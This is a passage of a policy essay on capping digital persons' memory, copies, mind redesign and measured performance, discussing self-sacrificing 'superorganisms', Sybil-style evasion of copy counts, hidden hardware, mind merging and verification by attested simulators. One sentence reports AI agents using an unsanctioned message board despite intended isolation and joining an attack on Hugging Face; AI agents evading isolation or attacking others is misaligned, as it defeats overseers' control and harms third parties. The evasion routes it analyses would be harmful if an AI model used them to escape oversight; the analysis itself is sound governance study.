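A digital person needs as much memory to run slowly as to run fast, so a cap on a lineage's total storage would restrict its slowest members most. A million copies running at a millionth of human speed together do as much thinking as one ordinary person, but they need up to a million times the storage. They are harmless at that speed but could become dangerous if somebody gave them faster hardware.

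Working memory is the most plausibly dangerous of the three kinds of memory and the hardest to check from outside. Storage is easier to check, at least on a known machine, but it is such a poor measure of danger that a cap would mainly restrict archivists and people whose brains use storage inefficiently. A society should leave memory uncapped. It may still want to keep records of large storage systems, because even paused people have to be stored, and the records would help it estimate how many could suddenly start running.

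## A cap on the number of copies

A stored person is harmless until somebody starts them, but one file is enough to start a thousand copies. Caps on speed and memory would not prevent this, so a society might also cap the number of copies in each lineage. Legislators would first have to define what counts as a copy.

### What counts as one

Suppose each lineage may have only one member running. The effect of this rule depends on how it treats some awkward cases.

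| Case | If it counts as an extra person, the cap forbids | If it does not, the cap permits |
|---|---|---|
| A stored backup | Insuring yourself against hardware failure | Storing a crowd that is ready to start |
| A paused copy | Pausing one version of yourself while another runs | Keeping a thousand specialists who take turns |
| Two copies in perfect step | Running a duplicate to catch hardware errors | Keeping a thousand duplicates who can separate at any moment |
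| A copy that ends after an hour | Sending a short-lived copy on an errand | Running any number of short-lived copies at once |
| Two copies merged again | Merging with your own copy | Connecting any number of copies into one large mind |

The number of backups affects how much warning society gets, even though one file is enough to make any number of copies. At 10 gigabits a second, sending the reference person's 350 terabytes to another machine takes a little over three days. If every new copy is then sent on in the same way, the number of copies doubles about every three days and reaches a million in about two months. A lineage that had already stored a million backups on suitable machines could skip those two months.

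Paused copies are a problem for the cap because computers switch between programs many times a second. A thousand copies could share one machine by taking turns, with only one running at any instant and the rest paused. Together they would do no more thinking than one person, but they could have a thousand different kinds of training. Legislators could prevent this by counting everyone who has run during the past day.

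Copies in perfect step also raise the question of whether they have one experience or two. If two identical computers run the same mind in the same virtual world from the same starting state, both go through the same thoughts. Bostrom (2006), in *Quantity of experience*, argues that there are two experiences. If there were only one, duplicating a brain in severe pain would add no suffering, so there would be no moral objection to it. And if the universe is infinite, as it may be, every possible human brain state almost certainly exists somewhere already, so on that view nobody could ever cause a new pain. He leaves open whether the two brains would be one person or two.

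Bostrom also asks when one mind becomes two. He imagines splitting every wire and component of a computer lengthwise to make two computers. In his view, the second mind appears once insulation separates the halves, even though the signals stay the same, because each half could then respond to different inputs on its own. Bostrom did not propose this as a test for a cap, but it would make a good one. Copies running in step add nothing to what a lineage can do, but if they could separate at any moment, the lineage could quickly have many minds working independently. If the insulation lets some signals through at random, Bostrom thinks there may be a fractional number of minds, so a cap that used this test would need a rule for rounding.

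### Superorganisms

Shulman gives the main reason to fear a crowd of copies more than a crowd of strangers. He defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations who are ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. His argument has five steps:

1. Copies of one saved emulation start with the same motives and loyalties, which their makers can test beforehand in staged situations.
2. Some people would accept deletion. They might think it no worse than forgetting an evening, or care more about a cause than about themselves.
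3. If the group deletes each copy after a short time and starts a fresh one, nobody lives long enough for their values to change.
4. People who share the same stable values can act together without contracts, courts or police.
5. Such groups would be more productive, so in open competition they would crowd out emulations who refuse deletion.

To support the second step, Shulman cites a survey of philosophers. More than a third thought a person survives a teleporter that destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. He admits that the question was about living on as your own copy, whereas a member of a superorganism dies while a sibling lives on. But even if very few people would accept that, a lineage could grow from any one of them.

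The fifth step relies on extreme competition. If anyone can copy a skilled worker, wages fall until they barely pay for the hardware, and even a modest advantage lets one lineage outbid the others for computers. Shulman concludes that superorganisms would come to predominate unless a world authority could control the competition. Superorganisms might also be more willing to fight. A war that killed 90% of the winning side would be a disaster for ordinary people, but a superorganism could replace its dead once it had built new hardware.

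Bostrom and Shulman add that the threat of personal punishment would not deter people willing to sacrifice themselves. Courts might have to target the group's goals or its creators instead, and a group with members in several countries could survive the actions of any one government.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that shared values are hard to maintain and that people can usually coordinate without them. Successful organisations often enforce loyalty within a team or firm, but achieve much less across a nation. People who do different work adapt to it, and their values may change along with their skills. A group could prevent this by always restarting the same version of a person, but it would lose much of what the copies learn, because there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind with all their skills. The version that is best on average may be much worse at each job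 than a specialist. More loyalty could also reduce some other ability, such as mental agility.

Hanson thinks that property, contracts and trade would provide most of the same benefits more cheaply. Before making a copy, an em could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay to live. He concludes that Shulman has shown, at most, that organisations of ems may be somewhat larger than ours.

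This is a good reply to the prediction that superorganisms will take over whole civilisations. It is less reassuring about a smaller group with a criminal plan. A thousand people who can trust one another for a week could do a great deal of harm. Conspirators need that trust because they cannot ask a court to enforce their contracts, and Hanson himself expects copies of the same trained em to coordinate a bit better than other workers.

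### One copy at a time

A cap of one running copy would prevent that conspiracy, but it would barely affect Shulman's way of working. People are much less productive when they are tired, distracted or bored, and they can't work while asleep. An emulation could save their state when they are at their best, start a copy from it for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. For a longer job, a copy would first learn what the job requires, and its saved state would become the new starting point. Shulman thinks this might multiply a person's output severalfold on tasks that take less than about an hour.

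If each copy lasts an hour, a lineage can run 8,760 well-rested copies in a year without ever running two at once. A cumulative cap, which counts every copy ever started, would prevent this. But it would also count harmless copies. A digital person moves to another computer by starting a copy there and deleting the old one. With a cumulative cap of 100, someone who moved once a month would run out of moves in a little over eight years.

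A better rule would limit how often a person may return to an earlier state. Someone who moves to a new computer continues from where they were, so the move would not count. Recovering from a hardware failure would count as one return. On trusted hardware, an outsider could detect a return without inspecting the person's mind, because the simulator's step count would jump backwards.

### Many attempts

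Copies also give a lineage more chances to succeed. If n independent attempts each have a probability p of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When p is 1% and each copy makes one attempt, this probability is about 10% for ten copies and 95% for 300. A society may therefore be able to tolerate the risk from one person but not from 300 copies of that person.

It also matters whether the attempts happen at the same time. Suppose each has a 1% chance of success and a 5% chance of alerting the police, who would stop the lineage. A person who can make only one attempt at a time has a one in six chance of succeeding before the police intervene. If 300 copies all try at once, the police find out too late, and the chance that at least one succeeds remains 95%. But if nobody would notice a failure, as when someone searches for a flaw in a program on their own machine,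 a cap of one copy at a time only causes delay. One person could make 300 one-hour attempts in under two weeks.

The formula does not apply to identical minds in identical circumstances. Bostrom's copies that run in step succeed or fail together, so 300 of them have the same 1% chance as one. Giving them different inputs may not help much if they all think alike. Suppose every copy favours the same plan, which has a 2% chance of being sound, and each has a 50% chance of carrying out a sound plan correctly. One copy then succeeds 1% of the time, but adding copies can never raise the chance above 2%. A lineage could reduce this problem by training its members differently or telling them to try different plans. A group of unrelated people would probably still share fewer blind spots.

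### Teams

Most large projects need people to work together rather than make separate attempts. Research on AI agents, which are language models that plan and use tools, suggests which kinds of work a team does better. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, using models from three companies and six sets of tasks. All had the same tools, instructions and computing budget. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator did 80.8% better than a single agent. On a planning game in which each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse.

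Extra agents also tended to make results worse when a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. Teams multiplied mistakes by a factor of 17.2 when the agents worked separately and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work. Adding agents helps more clearly on tasks that need only one answer and no interaction. Kim and colleagues cite steady gains with team size on such tasks, with a team of five scoring 89% on a programming test. They conclude that on longer tasks, the number of agents matters less than whether the team's organisation suits the work.

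Digital persons might work together better than these agents. The study kept the total computing budget fixed, so each member of a team had less computing power. A lineage that adds copies can add hardware too. Copies also share all their memories up to the moment they split, so they have less to explain to one another. Even so, a thousand copies may be little better than one person at a problem whose steps must be done in order.

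A team can also form without anyone's permission. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents communicated through an unsanctioned message board during a test in which OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

### When a team becomes one mind

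Kim and colleagues attribute part of the overhead of teamwork to each agent having to compress what it knows into messages. Copies with a fast enough connection could avoid much of this overhead, and with enough connections they might become one larger mind.

In *Coalescing Minds*, Sotala and Valpola (2012) consider how two minds might merge. The two halves of a human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres. Cutting those fibres, they write, leaves two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge and attention, and connecting two brains could merge two minds into one. They guess that this would take a similar number of connections, probably at least millions. The brain implant they describe has 96 electrodes, far fewer than biological brains would need. But for two emulations on one computer, connecting neurons in different brains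 may be little harder than connecting neurons in the same brain.

By a rough calculation, an ordinary network could also connect emulations in different buildings. Suppose each fibre carries 0.1 to 1 signals a second, the rate Carlsmith assumes for synapses, and each signal needs a 28-bit number to identify its fibre. The whole bundle then carries 0.6 to 7 gigabits a second, which fits within a single 10-gigabit connection. An inspector who found only a few kilobits a second passing between two copies could conclude that they were talking rather than merging. Measuring network traffic would not help the inspector with two copies on the same machine.

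Merging can also be partial. Two minds could share their memories but keep separate trains of thought, or exchange information only now and then. Sotala and Valpola describe an economist and a physicist who merge and notice a link between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Besides a good connection, each brain would need to learn what the other's signals mean. Sotala and Valpola expect a brain to need at least days, and more likely months or years, to integrate with an artificial extension of itself. Copies who had only just split might learn faster, but nobody knows.

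If the cap counts a merged group as one person, a lineage can get around it by connecting its members, and the resulting mind may be more dangerous than its members were as a team. If the cap counts every former member, it becomes a limit on the size of a mind. A simpler solution is to limit the speed of connections between minds and leave the count alone.

### Counting copies from outside

Counting emulations is fairly easy on a registered machine, because an attested simulator could report how many brains it is running, just as it could report their speed. Without that report, an inspector could learn very little about the number from the hardware, because how many minds it can run depends on their speed and efficiency. The amount of storage would not establish the number either. Copies who split an hour ago are still nearly identical, so the simulator could store one in full and record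 only how the others differ.

A lineage could also register its copies as unrelated people, each apparently within the cap. Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. In *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur asks how a computer on a network can tell whether two identities belong to different machines. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, the only direct evidence is that together they can do something one machine could not, such as solve two hard puzzles within a time limit.

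Douceur proves that such tests have serious limits. A machine with a hundred times the minimum resources can pose as a hundred machines. If the tests are not simultaneous, even a weak machine can take them one after another under any number of names. Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones does not help, because once there are enough false identities, they can vouch for any number of others.

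Only a trusted authority that certifies identities could eliminate the attack. But *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that Douceur gives no method for ensuring that each person gets exactly one certificate, and that in practice somebody has to check by hand or in person. A digital person has no body to check, and two copies of the same person are both real minds that can answer an official's questions. To show that they belong to one lineage, the authority might have to compare their memories, which means reading mental content. It could instead issue a certificate when it scans a biological brain, but this would not work for designed minds or for brains scanned in secret.

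Hidden hardware is especially dangerous here, because a single missed copy can be copied many times. Hanson thinks regulating copying would require strong surveillance, and Shulman expects the rules to be hard to enforce without emulated police officers. Breaking the rules would also be very profitable. Sotala and Valpola imagine a profession in which the best worker is 0.1 per cent better than the second best and is happy to be copied without limit. Employers might then copy only that worker, perhaps millions of times.

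An illegal copy that the police find is still a person, and may have done nothing wrong. Deleting them would kill them, but letting them live as a full citizen could reward whoever made the copy. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might limit the political power of people created by illegal mass copying, to reduce the incentive to make them.

### Sharing a vote

Elections need some protection even if nobody can count copies. Bostrom and Shulman argue that once somebody can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either regulate their creation or change the principle of one person, one vote. One possible change is to give a single vote to each person who once had a biological brain and make all their copies share it, so that copying brings no extra votes.

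The rule has drawbacks. A copy who split off fifty years ago may disagree with the rest of the lineage about everything and still have only a thousandth of a vote. Designed minds have no biological original, so they would need a different rule or have no vote. Sharing votes also does not limit the power a lineage gains outside elections, for example by hacking or by taking over a profession.

### Where a cap on copies would help

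A cap on copies is worth having for emulations on registered machines. Forming a large group whose members trust one another completely is among the most plausible ways for ordinary minds to overwhelm a society, and the cap directly limits the size of that group. It should count every mind that can run independently, except a few registered backups. The law would also need to limit fast connections between minds and returns to saved states. A cap of ten would allow enough copies for errands and a second career, and most harmless people could tolerate it.

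The cap would be much less useful for designed minds, since it may be impossible to tell how many persons one program contains. It also would not stop a lineage from using one very fast or redesigned copy instead of a thousand ordinary ones. Above all, enforcing it depends on finding hidden computers. A society that will not accept searches of private machines should still make copies share votes, but its cap would mainly restrict people willing to obey it.

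## A cap on changes to the mind's design

Even under a cap on copies, one redesigned person might achieve as much as a thousand ordinary people. A society could therefore limit how far digital persons may change the way their minds work. This would be the most direct protection against a quality superintelligence, a mind that can do intellectual work no human can. But while a law can set a limit of ten copies or ten times human speed, redesign has no unit of measurement, so legislators would have to decide which changes count.

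### Where learning ends

Everyone's brain changes when they learn something, and a cap must not forbid that. The changes open to an emulation run roughly from ordinary to radical:

1. Studying strengthens and weakens synapses by the brain's own rules.
2. Medication, such as caffeine, alters the brain's chemistry for a while.
3. A simulated drug has a similar effect because somebody changes numbers in the emulation. Unlike a real drug, it can act on chosen neurons and spare the rest.
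4. Simulated surgery or a simulated genetic change alters how neurons connect or behave.
5. Added neurons enlarge a part that the brain already has.
6. A new mental module gives the mind a part that no human brain has.

Sotala uses "module" to mean a part of a mind that specialises in one kind of information and exploits its regularities. Vision, for example, picks out what stays the same when the light changes, so a blue object looks blue under both yellow and red light. He mentions a proposal for a "codic cortex" that would do the same for computer programs. It might let a person see at a glance that two programs both compute the Fibonacci numbers, even though their code looks different. A module for designing modules would matter most, because improving it would improve every later module.

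Few people would want to forbid the first two changes or permit the last without scrutiny, but a principled line between them is hard to find.

A cap could define learning as change through experience and redesign as change written directly into the mind, but this may not be a sensible boundary. Sotala expects digital minds to share skills as self-contained modules. A person who pastes in a copy's knowledge of French might end up in much the same state as if they had taken a course, and it is hard to see why only one should be illegal. Experience can also be engineered. Shulman imagines trying out teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keeping the best students, which could change a lineage a great deal without any direct edits.

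A programmer might separate learning from redesign by distinguishing data from code, which is a clear line but would miss some redesigns. Learning changes the strengths of synapses, which are data, while changing the rules that every simulated neuron follows means changing the code. But the simulator also treats added neurons as data, along with any new module built from ordinary simulated neurons. Somebody could even overwrite one person's entire brain with another's without changing the code.

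The size of a change is also a poor guide to whether it alters the mind's design. At the two bits per second that Landauer measured, a person who is awake 16 hours a day adds about 40 million bits to their memory in a year. Changing a single 32-bit number might be enough to double the rate at which all their synapses change.

Legislators could permit any feature that some human brain has had and forbid all others. This rule would allow most treatments for illness, but a person could combine features that have never occurred together. If each of ten independent gifts occurs in one human in a hundred, the chance of having all ten is one in 10^20, and only about 10^11 humans have ever lived. The rule would also forbid harmless new features, such as a sense of magnetic north.

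Counting only the changes that make a person more capable does not help either, because somebody would have to test the person to identify those changes. The rule would then be a cap on measured performance.

A law can still draw a somewhat arbitrary line, as it does with the age of majority. It could forbid all direct edits except those on a public list, much as countries allow only approved medicines to be sold. Such a ban makes sense only if redesign contributes a lot to the danger.

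### What apes suggest about design

The comparison with other apes is a common reason to fear redesign. *Continuing the takeoffs debate* states the argument as it applies to AI: humans became far more capable within a few million years of diverging from chimpanzees, which was very fast by earlier standards. If a modest change to an ape's brain caused that jump, a modest change to a human brain might cause another.

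However, the human brain's abilities may come more from its size than from a new design. In *The Human Brain in Numbers*, Herculano-Houzel (2009) compared how many neurons different mammals have. She told Muehlhauser (2014, *Suzana Herculano-Houzel on cognitive ability and brain size*) that her laboratory dissolves brain tissue into a "soup" of known volume and counts the cell nuclei in samples of it. Each cell has exactly one nucleus, so this gives the number of cells.

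Herculano-Houzel worked out from other primates how brain weight grows with the number of neurons. The rule predicts that a primate brain of 1.5 kilograms has 93 billion neurons, and human brains have about 86 billion. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, asks whether anybody really knows that number, while Lent (2025), in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, defends the counting method, which he helped to develop. A moderate error would matter little here, since *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* puts the chimpanzee's total at only 28 billion.

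According to *Unraveling mechanisms of human brain evolution*, human brains show few qualitative differences from those of other primates, which even have counterparts of the areas we use for language. So the step from ape to human apparently needed no wholly new module, and a law that banned only new modules would permit a similar step. To prevent one, the law would also have to cover added neurons.

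The number of neurons in a brain does not fully explain its cognitive ability. Herculano-Houzel had predicted that an elephant would have fewer neurons than a human, but it has about 257 billion, three times as many. However, 98% of them are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement, and the elephant's cerebral cortex has only a third as many neurons as ours. She concluded that cognitive ability depends on the number of neurons in the cortex, not in the whole brain. That is plausible, though she narrowed the hypothesis after the first version had failed. If she is right, cognitive ability also depends on where the neurons are, which is part of the brain's design.

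Primates also have large numbers of neurons because of how their brains are designed. In rodents, brains with more neurons also have bigger neurons, so a brain with ten times as many neurons weighs 35 times as much. In primates it weighs only 11 times as much. A rodent brain the size of ours would have just 12 billion neurons.

Small changes in design can also produce large changes in size. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor for the evolution of higher forms of intelligence* attributes the size and structure of the human brain mainly to altered activity in a few regulators, which let the brain keep growing at its foetal rate into early infancy. An emulation isn't limited by the size of a skull or the need to find food, so it could keep adding neurons as long as it had the hardware.

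Nobody knows how much that would achieve. Humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and by the same rules gorillas should have about three times as many as baboons. Herculano-Houzel suggests that the difference between humans and gorillas may matter much more, because neurons work in combination and new abilities may appear beyond certain thresholds. She also warns against applying her comparisons of species to individual people, whose abilities probably depend more on how their neurons connect. Vinding, in *Consciousness*, calls the gap in understanding and technology between humans and chimpanzees a "zero-to-one difference that cannot be repeated". A species can learn to build on its ancestors' discoveries only once, and a digital person with a larger brain would join a society that already does so.

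The comparison between humans and apes gives some reason to limit redesign, if "redesign" includes enlarging the brain. It doesn't show whether the next enlargement would transform the mind's abilities or improve them only slightly.

### Large gains or limited tweaks

Sotala thinks that a mind able to design its own modules might eventually outperform biological minds in any domain, even on hardware no better than a brain. He adds that this and several other advantages depend on how easy minds are to understand and modify. Engineers may find large improvements quickly if a short theory can explain general intelligence, as relativity explains gravity, but progress could be slow and difficult if intelligence is more like a collection of special tricks.

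In his book, Hanson assumes that brains remain so poorly understood that nobody can usefully reorganise an em beyond "a limited set of tweaks". This assumption may need to hold only briefly, because he expects the age of ems to last a year or two by the clock. But ems in his scenario typically run at 1,000 times human speed, so that period would contain at least 1,000 subjective years of research.

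"Limited" changes could also have a large combined effect. When Hanson discusses wages, he supposes that about 1,000 useful tweaks are available. If all of them worked together and each raised a person's output by 0.1%, they would multiply it by 2.7. At 1% each, they would multiply it by about 21,000. He doesn't claim that they would combine like this, and many probably suit different jobs or interfere with each other.

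People's abilities vary widely although their brains have almost the same design, but this doesn't show that small changes to the design would bring large gains. Some of the variation may come from small faults. Removing one bolt can stop an engine, but that doesn't mean adding a bolt would double its power. Grace (2015), in *Making or breaking a thinking machine*, calls a related argument about AI "superficially plausible".

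Animal experiments give better evidence that simple changes can help. *Brain developmental and cortical connectivity changes in transgenic monkeys carrying the human-specific duplicated gene SRGAP2C* describes macaques with a gene that normally only humans have. Their brains matured more slowly than usual, and they were better at planning and carrying out movements. *The Control of Cortical Folding* describes mice with an overactive human gene, SERPINA3. These mice grew more neurons in the upper layers of the cortex and did better on tests of learning and memory. But both genes act while a brain is growing, so copying the effect might require growing a new simulated brain instead of editing an adult's.

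Shulman's method could find improvements without a theory of the brain:

1. Save the state of a skilled emulation and start thousands or millions of copies.
2. Give each copy a different alteration, mimicking a drug, an operation or a genetic change.
3. Test how well the altered copies think and work.
4. Delete the failures, use the best copy as the template for the next generation, and repeat.

Shulman expects most alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill. The method still works if a few succeed and somebody is willing to delete the rest. Suppose one alteration in 10,000 raises performance by 1%, and successful alterations can be combined. A round of 10,000 copies then yields one improvement on average, and 70 rounds double performance. At one round per month, this takes about six years and creates 700,000 people, nearly all of whom are deleted. Running 10,000 reference persons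 at once would use half of the world's frontier AI chips, although emulations that needed only 10^15 FLOP/s each would use 0.05%.

Blind trials would probably find tweaks more easily than new modules. Half a codic cortex may be useless, so a search that keeps only immediate improvements would discard it. Short tests could also miss damage that takes years to appear, and some alterations may help only the person they were tried on. Shulman's and Hanson's views are therefore closer than they seem. Early emulations will probably have many small improvements available and few large ones, but there is no good reason to expect that to last once researchers understand brains better.

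Shulman warns that competition could force nearly everyone to adopt an alteration that makes people more productive but also more likely to go insane or change their values. He fears that this could eventually produce a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. A limit on alterations would protect people who would rather stay as they are.

### Proving that nobody has edited a mind

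An outsider might be able to check such a limit without seeing any mental content, because an emulation has two parts, a simulator and a personal state. The simulator is a program that can be the same for everyone. The personal state records which neurons a particular brain has, how they connect and what each is doing. If s is the state at one moment, x is the sensory input, and F is the simulator, then the next state is F(s, x). An edit is a change of state that this equation doesn't account for.

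Nobody appears to have built a check of this kind for an emulation, but existing methods suggest how one could work:

1. An authority approves a simulator and publishes its hash. Trusted hardware attests that the person's machine runs that program.
2. When the person registers, the machine publishes a fingerprint of their state.
3. Every second, it publishes fingerprints of the new state and of the inputs since the last one.
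4. It then gives a zero-knowledge proof that it knows an old state, inputs and a new state that match the fingerprints and satisfy the equation.

If somebody adds neurons or rewrites a memory between two steps, the new state no longer follows from the old one, so the machine can't produce a valid proof. The outsider learns from a valid proof that nobody has edited the person, but not what the person remembers or thinks.

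The approved simulator must accept inputs only through the senses, because an "input" that could set synapses directly would let any edit pass as an experience. If the simulator adds random noise to the neurons, neither the person nor the operator may choose the noise, since whoever chose it could slowly steer the mind.

The obstacle is that proving every second as it happened would take about 300 times as much hardware as running the person, even at the fastest proving speed a company has claimed.

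Checking a random sample would take far less computing power. At the same speed, fewer than four H100s could prove one randomly chosen second a day. This would soon expose someone who ran a forbidden simulator all the time. But an edit can happen in one second and last for the rest of the person's life, and a random check has a one in 86,400 chance of landing on that second.

Letting trusted hardware check and sign every step would be more practical. If the authority distrusts the manufacturer, a second machine with another manufacturer's chips could repeat the computation from the same inputs and compare fingerprints. That takes about as much computing as running the person twice. But the second machine holds a complete copy of the person's mind, so the person has to trust its maker not to steal that copy. It also runs their thoughts a second time, so on Bostrom's view every experience occurs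 twice.

### What the proof would miss

The proof covers only changes made after the first recorded state. A brain scan will have gaps and errors that somebody will have to repair before the emulation can run, and those repairs could include improvements. The authority could require the scanner to sign its raw data and could extend the proof to cover an approved repair program, but this would not help with people scanned before the law existed.

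Learning remains legal, so an unedited person can still become an expert in virology or computer security. But Hanson expects brains to become less flexible with experience, until ems can't compete with younger ones after a few subjective centuries. Restoring an old mind's flexibility would require an edit, so the cap might limit how much any one mind can learn, which a cap on speed does not. A lineage could get around this by starting a younger copy, but that copy would have to learn everything again.

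The same example shows that the cap would also block harmless changes. An old person who wants a flexible brain to go on learning threatens nobody, and neither does someone who wants an edit to end chronic pain. The public list could include such treatments. A zero-knowledge proof can show that each change was either an ordinary step or a listed edit without revealing which, so a person could be treated for depression in private.

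A person can also improve their abilities without editing their own mind, by using a separate program through their ordinary senses. Someone who asks a program to compare two pieces of code gets part of the benefit of a codic cortex, though more slowly.

The largest gap concerns designed minds, some of which may be a single program that rewrites itself as it learns, with no fixed simulator underneath. An authority could always treat the computer's basic instructions as the simulator and everything else as the state. But the proof would then show only that the computer had carried out its instructions correctly, which would be true no matter how radically the mind had redesigned itself.

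### Letting an earlier self decide

Bostrom and Shulman suggest restricting certain kinds of mental modification, and having earlier saved states of a digital mind approve or veto later changes after seeing their effects. They offer both as safeguards against misuse, not as limits on capability. For example, an employer, a religious group or a government might press people to become more loyal. People might also misjudge a change to their own motives and then, because of their new motives, no longer want to reverse it.

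To use the veto, a person might save their state before making the change, then live with the change for a year. Somebody would then wake the saved version, who would review the year and decide whether to keep the change. The saved version still has the old values, so the change can't directly corrupt its judgement.

If the change made the person more persuasive, they could talk their earlier self into approving it. A veto also raises the question of what happens to the changed person, who has lived for a year and may not want to disappear. Small changes can also add up, so that each version approves of the next even though the first would have been horrified by the last. Waking the first version for every decision would prevent this, but it would give permanent authority over their successors to someone who knows little about the present.

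The earlier self's veto also fails to limit dangerous capability, because the earlier self of someone who enlarged their brain to gain power over others would approve of the result. The veto protects only that person's values, so society needs its own say over changes that affect everyone else.

### A ban with exceptions

A society should forbid direct edits to an emulation's mind, except those on a public list that starts with medical treatments and grows as evidence accumulates. Adding neurons should count as an edit even when they only enlarge an existing part. The ban would be stricter than the danger requires, because most edits people want are harmless. But it would keep each emulation close to a kind of mind society has long experience with, and giving earlier selves a veto could protect people who use the exceptions. Trusted hardware could enforce the ban on registered machines while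 complete proofs remain impractical.

A ban on changes to a mind's design would leave a gifted and malicious human mind as dangerous as before. It would also not protect against designed minds that change themselves as part of their normal operation. An authority would have to assess what those minds can do instead of how they have changed.

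## A cap on measured performance

An authority may be unable to tell how fast a designed mind thinks or how many persons it contains, but it can give that mind the same exam as everybody else. An exam measures what a person can do, whatever their mind is made of. Dangerous capability also depends on what a person can do, so performance seems the natural thing to limit.

### One score for every mind

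The simplest version would cap general ability with a single number. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, propose one that applies to any agent, whether human, animal or machine. It measures the agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
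- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game of chess, which answers each action with an observation and a reward.
- E contains every environment that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
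- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight in the total, which halves with every extra bit.

For example, an environment with a complexity of 3 bits has a weight of 1/8, and one with 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024. An agent that earns the full reward in the first and nothing in the second gets 0.125 from the pair, while an agent with the reverse results gets about 0.001. Legg and Hutter justify these weights by Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects this justification.

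Nobody can compute the score, because the sum has infinitely many terms and no program can work out Kolmogorov complexity in general. To confirm that a program is the shortest one for an environment, a researcher would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those run forever, and no general method can tell which will eventually stop. A researcher can show that K is at most 500 bits by writing a program of that length, but usually can't show that no shorter program would work.

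The score also depends on the programming language in which the programs are written. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that this choice can change the score enormously, although Legg and Hutter had expected it to matter little because translating from one reasonable language to another adds only a fixed number of bits. For example, a language can give 99.9% of the weight to an environment in which one first action brings the full reward forever and any other brings nothing. An agent then scores above 0.999 or below 0.001 depending on that single action. With a similarly chosen language, an agent that does nothing can come arbitrarily close to the top score. Leike and Hutter regard such languages as unnatural, but nobody has found a convincing definition of a natural one. A legislature that picked the language would therefore be partly deciding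 who exceeds the cap.

Even a perfectly calculated score would not identify the people a cap is meant to stop. Legg and Hutter point out that Deep Blue, IBM's superb chess computer, would score lower than a very simple program that learns a little in almost any environment. According to *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), environments with a complexity of at most 100 bits determine almost the whole score. Going from useless to perfect in an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe raises the score by only about 10^−301. Designing a pathogen or breaking into a power grid presumably takes far more than 1,000 bits to describe, so a person could master either without visibly changing their score. It is also unclear where to set the cap, since Legg and Hutter do not know how well a human would score.

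The formula is still useful in theory. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) places AI systems on a continuum of machine intelligence that ends in a theoretical optimum. But a legislature needs a test that someone can run in practice.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) offers a test in which, unusually, the examiner can be less capable than the candidate. Each question gives the start of a sequence and asks for the rest. One begins "Italy, Slovenia, Croatia", and the pattern is Mediterranean countries in clockwise order. The examiner starts from the pattern, so it can check an answer it could not have found. Difficulty is the length of the shortest description of the pattern plus the logarithm of the time needed to carry it out. Including time makes difficulty computable in principle, because a program that runs for too long can be abandoned. Among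 twelve language models, performance fell as difficulty rose, with a correlation of −0.79. The examiner, a model with only 14 billion parameters, could certify questions over a range of about 190 bits of difficulty that were too hard for the strongest model.

An authority staffed by ordinary humans would need a test like this to measure a superior mind. But the test measures only the ability to find patterns in sequences, and a very high score is weak evidence of whether the candidate can build a weapon.

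### Limits on particular abilities

AI companies set thresholds for particular dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three models in that family as "High" in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, but rates none of them High in AI self-improvement. The rating does not forbid anything by itself, and OpenAI released all three models with safeguards suited to each one's abilities.

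Koessler and colleagues describe how to choose such thresholds. A company or regulator first decides how much risk is acceptable, then traces the ways an AI system could cause the harm, and works out the level of ability at which the risk would become too great. Lawmakers could use the same method to set limits for digital persons. A law might, for instance, prohibit the ability to design a new pandemic virus but allow mathematical genius. Such limits would track danger much better than a cap on a general score.

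But the abilities interact, so a person could stay below every separate limit and still be dangerous. Raman and colleagues give the example of someone who uses a highly autonomous model to help with a cyberattack, and they advise regulators to examine combinations of abilities and leave a margin of safety. The limits would also restrict harmless people, since a security engineer who protects a hospital needs most of the skills of someone who attacks it.

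A person who exceeds one of these limits may have no acceptable way to comply. Someone running too fast can slow down, and someone with too many copies can pause a few, but someone who knows too much virology cannot choose to forget it. The authority would have to erase part of their memory, which would be editing the person, or slow them down or take away their hardware, which would be limiting something other than measured performance. A company can keep a dangerous model on its own servers, but confining a digital person in the same way would be imprisoning them for their abilities.

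### The police applicant who scored too high

Upper limits on test scores are rare, but one was challenged in court. In March 1996, Robert Jordan and 500 other people took a written test for police jobs in southeastern Connecticut. Jordan scored 33 on the Wonderlic, the part that measured cognitive ability, but the city of New London interviewed only applicants who scored between 20 and 27. Jordan, who was 46, at first suspected age discrimination, and he sued when he learned that his score was too high. ABC News' *Court OKs Barring High IQs for Cops* (2000) equates his score with an IQ of 125 and the average police officer's score, 21 to 22, with an IQ of 104.

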